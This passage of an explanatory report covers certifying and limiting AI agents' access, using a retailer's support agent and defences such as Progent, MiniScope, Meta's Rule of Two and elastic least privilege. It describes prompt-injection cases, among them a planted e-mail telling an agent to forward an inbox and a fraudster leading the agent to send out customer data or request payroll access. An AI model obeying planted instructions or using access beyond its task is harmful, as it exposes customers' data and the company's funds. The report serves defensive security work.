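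Students who know they are in a study may try harder than a busy department head, and half the entries were wrong, which makes wrong ones easier to find. Baumer and one of his co-authors also work for Nexis, which makes the review software they used, although the disappointing result for "reject" does not look promotional. Even so, the gap between 5% and 76% is striking. One plausible explanation is the page describing what each team does, and someone reviewing an agent's access rarely has a comparable page.

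The accuracy of real reviews is also difficult to measure because a company seldom knows which decisions were right. Groll and colleagues adapted a method from crowdsourcing research to judge reviewers' decisions afterwards. Such methods presumably work best when many people judge similar entries, as they do for a large sales force but not for a single AI support agent with an unusual set of connections.

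### How long an unneeded permission lasts

Companies tend to discuss access reviews in terms of how often they hold them. If reviews happen every 90 days, a permission added at a random time exists for 45 days on average before the next one. In that time, an agent that makes two calls a second can make almost 7.8 million calls.

This assumes that the first review catches the problem. Suppose reviews take place every *T* days and each has a chance *p* of removing an unneeded permission. The permission then lasts on average

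*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* days.

With quarterly reviews and the students' 76%, that comes to about 73 days. With the real company's 5% (1 in 19), it comes to 1,665 days, or more than four and a half years. Monthly reviews of the same quality would reduce this to about 18 months, still far longer than 73 days, and would require three times as many forms. The real time for poor reviews is probably longer, because the formula treats each review as independent, but a reviewer who kept an entry in March is likely to keep it again in June.

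A quarterly review is also likely to miss short-lived agents. An agent that exists for two hours at a random time in a 90-day quarter has a chance of 2 / (90 × 24), or about 0.09%, of existing when the identity team draws up its list. If the retailer ran 1,000 such agents in a quarter, it could expect to find about one. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe how agents can multiply without anyone planning it, when an agent starts three subordinate agents in the middle of a task, each of which needs its own access and may start more.

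How much this matters depends on how the short-lived agents get access. If they all share a permanent service account, that account appears in every review, and a reviewer who examined it could limit all 1,000 agents at once. If each agent gets a new credential that expires when the agent shuts down, no credentials are left to review at the end of the quarter, so the company has to check the program or rule that issues them. The worst case is an agent that shuts down after two hours but leaves behind a key that works for a year. According to NIST's blog post, many people who deploy short-lived agents don't realise that the credentials need to be short-lived too.

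### What the rules already require

Most of the rules that lead companies to review access predate AI agents, but several are broad enough to cover agents. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data. NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies, and many other organisations use it voluntarily. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for security management that companies can be certified against.

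| Rule | What the organisation has to review | How often |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, 7.2.4 | User accounts and their privileges, including vendors' accounts | At least every six months |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts and their privileges | At an interval it sets through its own risk analysis |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-2 | Accounts, which can include service accounts | At an interval it chooses |
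| NIST SP 800-53, AC-6(7) | Privileges of the roles or classes of users it selects | At an interval it chooses |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, control 5.18 | Access rights to information and related assets | According to its own access policy |

PCI DSS covers agents most clearly. An agent with its own account in a system that handles card data falls under requirement 7.2.5.1, which has been mandatory since the end of March 2025. Management must acknowledge that the account's access is still appropriate for its function. If an agent works through an employee's account, its access is reviewed as the employee's under 7.2.4. But the standard covers only card data and the systems that handle or can affect it. The retailer's billing identity would probably be in scope and its support mailbox probably would not, so a PCI review wouldn't examine them together.

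The other two standards leave more for the organisation to decide. Under AC-6(7), it could select "employees" as the class of users to review and leave out every agent, though AC-2 would still require it to review the accounts themselves. ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001, recommends separate approval and independent, continuing oversight for identities that belong to non-human entities.

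Baumer and colleagues list the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on listed companies' accounts, among the regulations that demand periodic access reviews. That demand comes more from how companies and auditors apply the Act than from its text, which requires management to assess internal controls over financial reporting. Auditors commonly treat access to financial systems as one of those controls. An agent that can issue refunds changes financial records, so an auditor of a listed retailer would have good reason to ask who reviews that access, but might have little interest in the agent's access to the customer table.

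The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by use and has no separate legal category for agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a customer-service agent isn't high-risk by default and mainly has to comply with transparency rules, while an agent that screens job applications is high-risk. The high-risk duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Kurtz and Krawiecka date these duties from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

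None of those duties is an access review, but they would be hard to fulfil without knowing what an agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's first task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory is closer to a list of effective authority than anything in the review requirements above. However, this is an interpretation by independent specialists, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents as of early 2026.

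A company can meet all the review requirements in the table without anyone judging an agent's combined access. An auditor checking compliance will usually look for evidence that the right people decided on each entry by the deadline, such as the head of support's tick beside "svc-rpt-02, db_datareader".

### NIST's work on agent identity

More specific guidance may come from a NIST project, though not soon. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working demonstrations of security standards, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that consists largely of questions. Its questions include how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The answer to the second question matters for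 access reviews because a quarterly list can include a fixed identity but will almost never include one that lasts two hours.

NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* in the programme of Identiverse, a digital identity conference. NIST's blog post, which draws on these comments, recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. It describes many of the difficulties as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. It also warns against relying too much on human approval, since users whose agents keep asking for permission learn to click "allow" without reading. A manager with 160 entries to certify could easily start approving them the same way.

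NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and it still accepts comments on a rolling basis. It has not yet released a draft project description, and the page leaves open whether the project will include a demonstration, so a company that has to review its agents this quarter can't wait for the result.

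### Can certification work for agents at all?

Kurtz and Krawiecka's table of risks says that human certification workflows "cannot be applied to AI agents", but their paper later recommends adapting those workflows to non-human identities. A designated owner would periodically vouch for each AI identity's access, with help from automated analysis of its behaviour. SC Media, which is just as critical of current practice, also advises companies to include agents in their quarterly reviews. Both recommendations depend on certification being possible for agents.

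The evidence suggests that companies review agents' access badly, or review the wrong unit. Reviews are done badly when entries are missing, reviewers don't know the agent's job, or permission names are unreadable. The last two problems also affect reviews of employees, as the interviews and experiments show, and a company could correct them without redesigning the review. Reviewing the wrong unit is harder to fix. A reviewer who sees one permission at a time can't judge a combination, and a list of the agents that exist on 30 June is of little use if most of them last two hours. A company could instead review an agent's whole set of permissions, or the template from which it creates short-lived agents, but it would then have to redesign the review.

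Kurtz and Krawiecka have a better argument for the stronger claim. An ordinary program follows steps that its designers could draw as a flow chart, so a reviewer can work out which permissions it needs. The permissions an agent needs in its fourth step depend on what it found in its second and decided in its third. On this view, nobody can honestly certify that a permission is necessary, because nobody knows what the agent will do next.

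This shows that certification can't guarantee that an agent's permissions exactly match its needs. But employees' work is unpredictable too, and a manager doesn't have to foresee every task to know that a marketing employee shouldn't pay refunds. The head of support could say just as confidently that her agent shouldn't have access to the payroll files. She needs to know the agent's purpose and what its access allows, and she can learn both without a flow chart.

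The argument is more persuasive about changes between reviews. If the retailer switches models in July, the June certification covered an agent that behaved differently, and even an excellent reviewer couldn't have accounted for the new model. Reviews on a fixed schedule can't solve this, but requiring a new review whenever the agent gets a new model or tool would solve part of it.

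## Carrying out a certification of an agent's access

In the June review, two reviewers each judged one part of the support agent's access, and nobody reviewed two other parts. To do better, the retailer has to show everything the agent can do to people who know its job. This takes a lot of work the first time. SC Media's article on governing agents' identities recommends starting with agents that reach sensitive data or perform privileged operations, and the support agent does both.

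### Choosing what to review

The review should cover one agent and every account, token and key it uses. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group for non-human identities, similarly advises that a review in Microsoft Entra include the agent identity, whoever is behind it and any related application. It calls anything less "a paper exercise". At the retailer, the reporting account and the head of support's token therefore belong in the same review as the billing identity, although neither is the agent's own.

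If a company runs hundreds of short-lived copies of an agent, it should certify the template that produces them, which Entra calls a blueprint. According to Microsoft, an administrator can either list the permission scopes that agents inherit from the blueprint or let them inherit everything available. With the second setting, any scope added to the blueprint later automatically reaches every agent made from it. A reviewer should insist on the list, because otherwise the certification may be out of date within a week.

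### Collecting permissions and removing unused ones

The identity team writes one line for each permission, using the inventory and the calculation of the agent's reach. Each line gives the credential, the recent use and the purpose, in words the owner can understand. For example, the team replaces "db_datareader" with "can read every table in the customer database, including the survey answers".

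The retailer should revoke any permission that has not been used recently and has no purpose anyone can name. If someone can name a purpose, it is safer to suspend the permission in a way that an administrator can quickly undo, and see whether any work fails. Removing unused permissions first also makes the later test of combinations easier, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 12 form only 66.

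Microsoft has a preview feature that does something similar for whole agents. Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An annual job would fail once in the 365 days between disabling and deletion, so somebody could notice before the identity is deleted. But the policy would never affect the support agent, because it works every day, even though it leaves some of its permissions unused.

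### What usage data can and cannot show

Rare but necessary access looks the same in a log as access nobody needs. If a permission is needed once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a 90-day log shows no use is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. Even a full year's log would miss it 37% of the time. The owner therefore has to supplement the log with knowledge of the job, particularly of emergencies and year-end work.

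Recorded use can also make access look necessary when it isn't. The reporting account reads every table each night, so software that checks only the database log would classify all of the account's access as necessary. The agent's record of its tool calls shows that the agent uses just one table. Even the agent's own use doesn't prove that it needs the access, as Yang and colleagues' experiment with powerful tools showed.

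Regular use also doesn't show that permanent access is safe. Kurtz and Krawiecka compare an agent that sends an e-mail with one that sends financial projections to an outside recipient at an unusual hour. Both may use the same credential and permission, so counting the e-mails sent wouldn't distinguish them.

### Testing the remaining permissions together

The retailer next compares the remaining permissions with its list of forbidden combinations. Three rules are enough for the support agent:

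- An agent that reads mail from outsiders may not both open customer records and write to an address an outsider chooses.
- Whoever judges a claim may pay no more than $100 on it.
- An agent that reads mail from outsiders may not send requests to an agent that can change access rights.

The first rule is looser than the "rule of two", which would forbid combining untrusted input, sensitive data and outside action in one session. The retailer can choose its own rules, but it should write them before it looks at the agent, because it is tempting to adjust a rule when a useful agent breaks it.

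### Who signs, and for what

The head of support, as the agent's owner, attests that it still answers customers' complaints about their own orders and that each remaining permission serves that purpose. She doesn't have to vouch for what a database role technically allows.

SC Media suggests that data owners approve access to sensitive data, system owners approve administrative privileges, and business process owners approve access that affects their work. This division is sensible, but it leaves nobody responsible for the agent's combined access. The retailer should send each data owner the full record, so that the database administrator sees that an agent reading the customer table can also e-mail strangers. Someone with authority over all four systems, here the operations director, then approves the combined access. If a data owner objects, the agent should lose the disputed access until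 the director decides, because otherwise it would keep that access for as long as the decision is delayed.

The reviewer decides whether to keep, narrow or revoke the access on each line. Narrowing often takes the most work, since somebody may have to create a new account or rewrite a tool. The record should include a deadline, after which the retailer revokes the broad permission even if the narrow one isn't ready.

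### The support agent's record

The top of the completed record identifies the agent and the people who answer for it.

- **Agent:** the support agent, including the reporting account, the billing identity, the document-store token and the mailbox key
- **Purpose:** answering customers' complaints about their own orders
- **Owner:** head of customer support
- **Approver of the combined access:** operations director
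- **Configuration:** the model, instructions and tool-server versions in use on 30 June
- **Next review:** 30 September, or sooner if a listed event occurs

The permissions follow, with the agent's use over the previous 90 days.

| Permission | Use | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | 9,410 reads | Identify the customer | Narrow to the record of the customer whose complaint it is handling |
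| Read the other database tables | None by the agent | None | Revoke, and give the agent its own account |
| Read invoices | 8,730 reads | Check what the customer paid | Keep |
| Pay refunds up to $250 | 1,120 refunds, 36 of them over $100 | Settle complaints | Narrow to $100, since the spring backlog is gone |
| Read the support guides | 6,200 reads | Apply the returns policy | Keep, through the agent's own identity |
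| Read everything else the head of support can open | 4 documents | None | Revoke |
| Read the support mailbox | 10,300 messages | Receive complaints | Keep |
| Reply to messages | 9,260 replies | Answer customers | Narrow to the address in the customer's record |
| Start a new message to any address | 31 messages, all to the courier | Ask about lost parcels | Revoke, because of what it combines with |
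| Forward incoming mail automatically | None | None | Revoke |
| Log in to the courier's customer portal | Unknown, as the courier keeps the log | None | Revoke, and change the exposed password |
| Read saved notes from earlier complaints | 2,900 reads | Recall a customer's case | Narrow by deleting notes when a case closes |

Most reviewers would approve the agent's permission to start new messages, because the agent used it last week, every message went to the courier, and the head of support can explain why. But the agent can also read mail from strangers and open customer records. Because it has all three permissions, an outsider could get it to send a customer's details to any address, which breaks the first rule. The agent could also e-mail the help-desk agent to ask for access to payroll files, which breaks the third rule.

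The agent can ask about parcels through a form that sends only a parcel number to the courier's fixed address, so it doesn't need to be able to write to everyone. The drawback of the narrower reply permission is that customers who write from an address the retailer doesn't have on file will have to wait for an employee.

### Confirming that the access is gone

An entry marked "revoked" records only a decision. Somebody should have the agent, or a test program with the same credentials, try each revoked operation and check that the system refuses it. The old database password needs a separate test because the nightly report also uses it, and it will still work for anyone who has a copy until the administrator changes it for the report too. At the retailer, the test might show that automatic forwarding still works because the mail vendor controls the setting. The retailer should then keep that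 line of the record open until the vendor turns forwarding off.

Review software can also delay the removal of access. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, another page of the same log, describes Entra reviews of access packages, which are bundles of permissions that a company assigns together. If a reviewer denies a package, Entra removes everything in it, but only when the review ends. A dangerous package denied on the first day of a 30-day review could therefore stay in place for another 29 days. The log also describes a preview report that finds access people or agents hold directly, outside a package, which is worth checking because removing the package may not remove that access.

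### Events that should trigger another review

A certification applies to a particular agent doing a particular job. When either changes, the retailer should repeat the steps that the change affects.

| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new function on a tool server | Permissions and combinations | Collect the new permissions, test combinations, ask the data owners |
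| New model | How the agent uses its permissions | Test its behaviour, then ask the owner to attest again |
| New owner | Whether somebody understands the agent | Have the new owner attest to its purpose |
| New task | Which permissions have a purpose | Check purposes, remove excess, test combinations |
| More access for a person or account the agent relies on | The agent's reach | Collect permissions again and test combinations |
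| New contact with another agent | Indirect reach | Test combinations |
| Security incident | Possibly anything | The full review |

Somebody has to report each event. The project team knows about a new model, but only the mail vendor knows when it adds a function to its server, so the retailer's contract should require the vendor to report it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that when a sponsor leaves, their agents pass silently to the sponsor's manager unless the company sets up notifications. Without them, the manager may not know about the agents and so be unable to certify their access.

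Scheduled reviews are still useful for catching events that nobody reported. SC Media recommends quarterly reviews for agents that automate tasks and monthly reviews of access patterns for agents that handle data, but offers no evidence for those intervals. The support agent fits both categories, as many agents will, so a full review each quarter and a review of its access patterns each month would be a reasonable starting point.

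### Periodic reviews or continuous checks

People disagree about how much of this a company should do on a schedule. The most familiar approach is to extend employee certification to agents. Companies already have the software, staff understand the process, and auditors accept the records. It also requires a named person to take responsibility for the access, which no automated check can do. But employee reviews find little of the excess access, and adding agents to the same lists would probably give tired reviewers more entries they can't judge.

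Kurtz and Krawiecka propose periodic certification that combines automated analysis of an agent's behaviour with an owner's attestation. Software can go through 9,410 database reads and find the unusual ones, while the head of support knows what the agent is supposed to do. Their wider framework compares each agent's behaviour with a documented baseline, and large enough deviations can lead to an alert, restricted access or human review.

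But if the agent had too much access from the start, the 31 messages to the courier would look normal against its baseline. Legitimate new work, such as a product recall, might look suspicious. The owner may also accept the software's recommendation without checking it. Baumer and colleagues' students didn't make more accurate decisions when the software preselected an answer, although that is a much cruder aid than an analysis of behaviour. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the combination in a single sentence and report no trial of it.

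The more radical position is to replace periodic review with continuous checks and no standing access. An agent would receive a permission when a task needed it and lose it afterwards. The best argument for this is that it limits how long an agent keeps access it doesn't need. If access expires after an hour, an unneeded permission lasts at most an hour, compared with about 73 days on average under quarterly reviews as accurate as the students'. Parkinson and colleagues propose a version in which agents get extra authority on short leases and automatically return to a small baseline.

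Somebody still has to decide what the agent may ask for. If the support agent can get refund rights whenever it asks, it has something close to permanent refund rights. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, the owner sets the outer limits in advance, and the organisation's security function sets the forbidden combinations. Those limits are standing decisions too, and they can go out of date. Parkinson and colleagues say that how well their approach works in practice is an open question.

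SC Media's case for continuous review relies on staff at Saviynt, a vendor that sells it. Saviynt's Manish Acharya describes an owner who can look at an agent's access at any time and remove what it no longer needs. That is faster than waiting three months for a review, but the owner may never look. His colleague Vibhuti Sinha still recommends periodic attestation by owners, and a new certification when an agent's capabilities or connections change.

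Microsoft sells conventional access reviews, access that expires, and help for reviewers. Bawa (2025) calls access reviews "often a checkbox exercise" in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, which introduces a Microsoft AI assistant for reviewers. This criticism is consistent with the independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the assistant makes reviewers more accurate.

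These positions are easier to combine than their advocates suggest. Kurtz and Krawiecka themselves eventually want agents to hold no standing access. Short-lived access is best for permissions that could allow serious harm and that the agent seldom needs. Continuous checks can catch a missing owner or a new tool within minutes. Reviewers can then use the scheduled review mainly to decide whether the agent should exist, what it may request, and which combinations of access it may never have. The retailer would have fewer lines to certify, but the head of support and the operations director would still need to sign.

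### What Microsoft Entra lets a reviewer certify

According to Microsoft, each agent identity in Entra has a page where an administrator or sponsor can see its owners, sponsors, granted permissions and sign-in logs. The features that prompt a person to confirm something cover less.

The best documented of these is the access package. Microsoft says an agent's package can contain group memberships, API permissions and Entra directory roles. It can't contain application roles, roles in SAP business software, or site roles in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service. A package can require up to three stages of approval, and the administrator sets how long an assignment lasts.

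As an assignment nears its end date, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor. The sponsor can request an extension if the policy allows one, and the request may go back to the approvers. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is an advantage over a review that leaves ignored entries in place. However, a necessary agent can stop working while its sponsor is on holiday, so the retailer should appoint a second sponsor.

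Entra also has lifecycle policies for agents, in preview. Their features include periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors, grace periods and enforcement, according to Daily.Entra.News. The policies apply to the agent as a whole, which is an improvement on reviewing accounts. In a May 2026 online discussion of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, a Microsoft employee said that agent reviews are meant to confirm that agents are still needed, owned and safe to use, and that the reviews were "handled manually" for the time being.

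Microsoft's documentation is less clear about full access reviews for agents. The *Manage agents* page lists access reviews among the ways to govern an agent's lifecycle, and the page on administrative roles makes sponsors accountable for those reviews. But the overview of agent governance explains expiry and extension and gives no review procedure. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow* reports that Entra now offers user-centric reviews for employees. A company that wants the equivalent for agents should test whether its version of the feature accepts an agent identity before planning a review campaign around it.

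Expiry, reconfirmation and inactivity policies help remove access that an agent no longer needs, but none of them compares the agent's permissions with one another. Entra also presumably wouldn't list the vendor's mailbox key or the agent's saved notes unless the retailer found a way to add them. Rules that run continuously have a similar limit. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee gave inactivity, a missing owner, risk signals and policy violations as examples of what such rules check. The support agent could pass the first three checks and keep its permission to e-mail anyone. It would fail the fourth only if the retailer had turned its forbidden combinations into policy. For now, the retailer would have to keep its record outside Entra and use Entra to carry out some of the decisions.

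### Signs of a review in name only

A very high approval rate is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove carelessness. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which may have been about right if nearly all the requests were reasonable. A rate is suspicious when it is much higher than the quality of the access justifies, as it probably was in the company Groll and colleagues studied.

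A review with no revocations is weak evidence of poor reviewing when it covers one agent, but strong evidence when it covers a whole company. Suppose 5% of permissions are excessive and a competent reviewer finds 76% of those, as the students did. That reviewer would revoke 3.8% of entries on average. The chance of no revocations would be 63% with 12 entries (0.962¹² ≈ 0.63) and less than one in a million with 400. The identity team can also test reviewers by adding a few invented entries that nobody should approve, such as payroll access for the support agent, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

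The time per decision also needs careful interpretation. Baumer and colleagues' students worked quickly and still found most of the excess, and a reviewer who knows an agent well may be quick too. But if the software shows twelve approvals in the same second, the reviewer probably used "select all". The support agent's record takes more than a minute to read, so a reviewer who signs after 20 seconds can't have judged the combined access.

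The last sign is an owner who has left the company. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's cloud services, warns that access reviews may go to an owner or sponsor who can no longer act on them because their account is disabled. Comparing owners with the current staff list will find those cases, but not a manager who inherited 30 agents when a colleague resigned and has approved all of them every quarter since. An auditor can find such a manager by phoning the owners of a few agents and asking what each agent does.

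## Limiting what an agent can hold at one time

Even a good review only removes access that an agent has already had, often for months. The retailer could also limit the access it gives the support agent. It could shorten the time the agent holds a permission, narrow what the permission allows during one complaint, or refuse to grant combinations of permissions that would be dangerous.

### Access that arrives with the task

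Under just-in-time access, an agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it when the task ends. The aim is for the agent to have no credentials or access rights between tasks, which Kurtz and Krawiecka call zero standing privilege. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to software that makes access decisions for other programs, gives the example of an agent that may create a ticket in only one project. Similarly, when a complaint arrives, a service could let the support agent read one customer's record and invoices for ten minutes.

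The main argument for such limits, made by Noyan in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. But a time limit alone does little to restrict a busy agent. The support agent received 10,300 messages in 90 days, or about 114 a day. If each message opened a ten-minute window for paying refunds, the windows would add up to 19 hours a day, and an attacker would rarely have to wait for one. The retailer gains much more by limiting each window to a single customer.

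The permission also has to end when the task does. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a grant. A system could check every refund properly and still leave the agent able to pay refunds an hour after the complaint closed. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that cover only named repositories and expire after an hour. According to Parkinson and colleagues, ending access sooner requires either a way to cancel tokens while they are in use or a program between the agent and GitHub.

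The hardest part is deciding what the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. Restricting the agent to the right tool isn't enough either, because a ten-minute token for the refund tool doesn't limit how much the agent may pay, or to whom.

### Checking each call outside the model

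*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the details of the call, and allows or forbids it. One rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called "alice". The checker applies the rules that forbid calls first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Because the checker is ordinary code, it still enforces these rules when an attacker has manipulated the model.

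Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and later propose changes. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. Shi and colleagues give this example:

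1. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain e-mail. The rules allow only a search for that e-mail.
2. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding three tools, and the approver agrees.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules automatically narrow to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending e-mail, the solver flags an expansion, which the approver can refuse.

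The researchers tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. In both tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with at most a marginal drop on some models.

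But the size of the improvement depends on the model. The 39.9% is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without any protection, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent cut that to 0.5%. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs.

The support agent has a more basic problem, because Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, and the retailer's requests arrive by e-mail from strangers. If the model writes its rules from the fraudster's message, they may well allow it to look up another customer's address. The retailer would have to supply the task itself, such as "answer the complaint in this message using the sender's own record", and treat the message as untrusted. Progent could then limit the lookup to one customer and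 the reply to the address on file, which would stop the theft.

### Choosing the narrowest set of scopes

Where Progent writes new rules for a task, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the OAuth scopes that services already offer. A service often has several scopes that allow the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope looks at the agent's plan and picks the set of scopes that covers it at the lowest total cost, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows:

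minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, where *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope picks scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't

The chosen scopes must cover every operation in the plan. Suppose an agent needs two operations. The narrowest scope for the first allows five operations, and the narrowest for the second allows four different ones, for a total of nine. If a third scope covers both needed operations and allows only seven in total, MiniScope picks that one, even though it isn't the narrowest scope for either operation.

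MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, either once, for the session, or always. The user's real credentials stay with MiniScope, which checks each call before passing it on. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an e-mail that contains an instruction to delete the e-mail afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the user sees a request for full access to Gmail instead of the narrower request they might have expected. The safeguard works only if the user notices the difference. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that stays within an approved scope, such as one that sends the reply to the wrong person.

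Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, using requests written by a language model. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the commercial models found the least permissive set 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. The researchers also examined ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to outside services and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for instance, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. These findings are useful evidence of excess access in real products, but the evaluation doesn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete under it, so MiniScope can't be compared with Progent on either measure.

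"Narrowest" also depends on what the formula measures. Because it counts operations, a scope that allows three operations, including deletion, scores lower than one that allows ten kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute a different measure, which a company worried about deletion should do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether two sets can tie for the lowest score. If they do, the formula doesn't favour the safer one.

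### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Progent and MiniScope both give an agent the permissions its task needs, even when those permissions are dangerous together. If a task needs three such permissions, a rule about combinations can block the third.

The best-known rule of this kind is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025. As Parkinson and colleagues summarise it, an agent may not combine all three of these in one session:

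- untrusted input, such as e-mail from strangers
- sensitive data, such as customer records
- a channel that reaches the outside world or changes something, such as sending mail or paying refunds

The support agent has all three, so it breaks the rule. A few months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had described a similar "lethal trifecta", but its third item covered only external communication. An agent that reads mail and customer records, and whose only action is paying refunds, would break Meta's rule without meeting all three of Willison's conditions.

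An agent that satisfies the rule by having only two of the three properties can still do harm. If it reads strangers' mail and pays refunds but never sees a customer record, a fraudster could trick it into paying them. If it reads records and sends letters but takes no outside input, it might still mix up two customers with the same name. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, not to test whether an agent is safe in general.

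The limit also depends on how tools are labeled. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out, because the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the website. If the retailer assumes the tool only reads and labels it as having no outside channel, the agent can hold a forbidden combination without anyone noticing.

### Elastic least privilege

In their October 2026 proposal, Parkinson and colleagues combine expiring access with forbidden combinations and add a price. They call the result elastic least privilege because an agent's authority stretches when a task needs more and then returns to its original size. It has five parts:

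- **Baseline:** the permissions an agent holds all the time, at no cost.
- **Envelope:** the most it can hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- **Ceiling:** the combinations that the organisation's security function forbids, including Meta's.
- **Leases:** time limits on everything above the baseline. In the paper's example, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.
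- **Budget:** an allowance that leased permissions use up minute by minute and that refills at a steady rate. If it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

A trusted service called the issuer enforces all five by controlling the credentials. The agent's planner, the model that chooses the next action, is given the penalty for each option. It can return a permission early to stop incurring the penalty for holding it.

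An agent remembers what it has read, so the ceiling covers past access as well as current access. Each permission has properties, such as "sensitive data", that stay with the session after the permission expires. An agent that read private files at 10:00 and lost access at 10:30 still can't publish anything at 11:00 if it has also read untrusted text. The properties disappear only when the session ends and the agent's context is discarded.

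### What a permission costs

The cost per minute of everything an agent holds above its baseline is:

cost = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

Here *w* is the power of each permission. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who may do what.

The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. With one of Meta's three properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before calculating a price. Because *s* applies to everything the agent has leased, a request that adds a new property also raises the price of the agent's existing leases.

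The factor *h* discourages repeated requests. It is 1 for an agent with no recent requests. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. The issuer counts refused requests too, so an agent that keeps asking pays more even if it gets nothing.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed charging for access in 2004. Officials would spend risk tokens to see classified documents. Later researchers worried that people would tire of deciding how to spend their tokens, or would use up whatever was left before their budget expired. An agent doesn't tire of comparing prices, but it also doesn't fear an audit, so Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer enforce the budget instead of relying on the agent to limit its own spending.

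### Fixing a build for 93 units

In the paper's worked example, the coding assistant from its GitHub discussion works for a user who maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The assistant's baseline lets it read the issues (problem reports) in the two public repositories. Anyone can write an issue, so every session has untrusted input, and *s* starts at 1.5.

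The user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in their own public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository is an outside channel, which raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together would therefore use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

The assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault and only then asks to write. As this is its second request in six minutes, *h* for the write permission is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. The cost of both permissions is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it has finished the repair and returns both permissions:

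6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If it had taken both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have paid 20 × 12 = 240.

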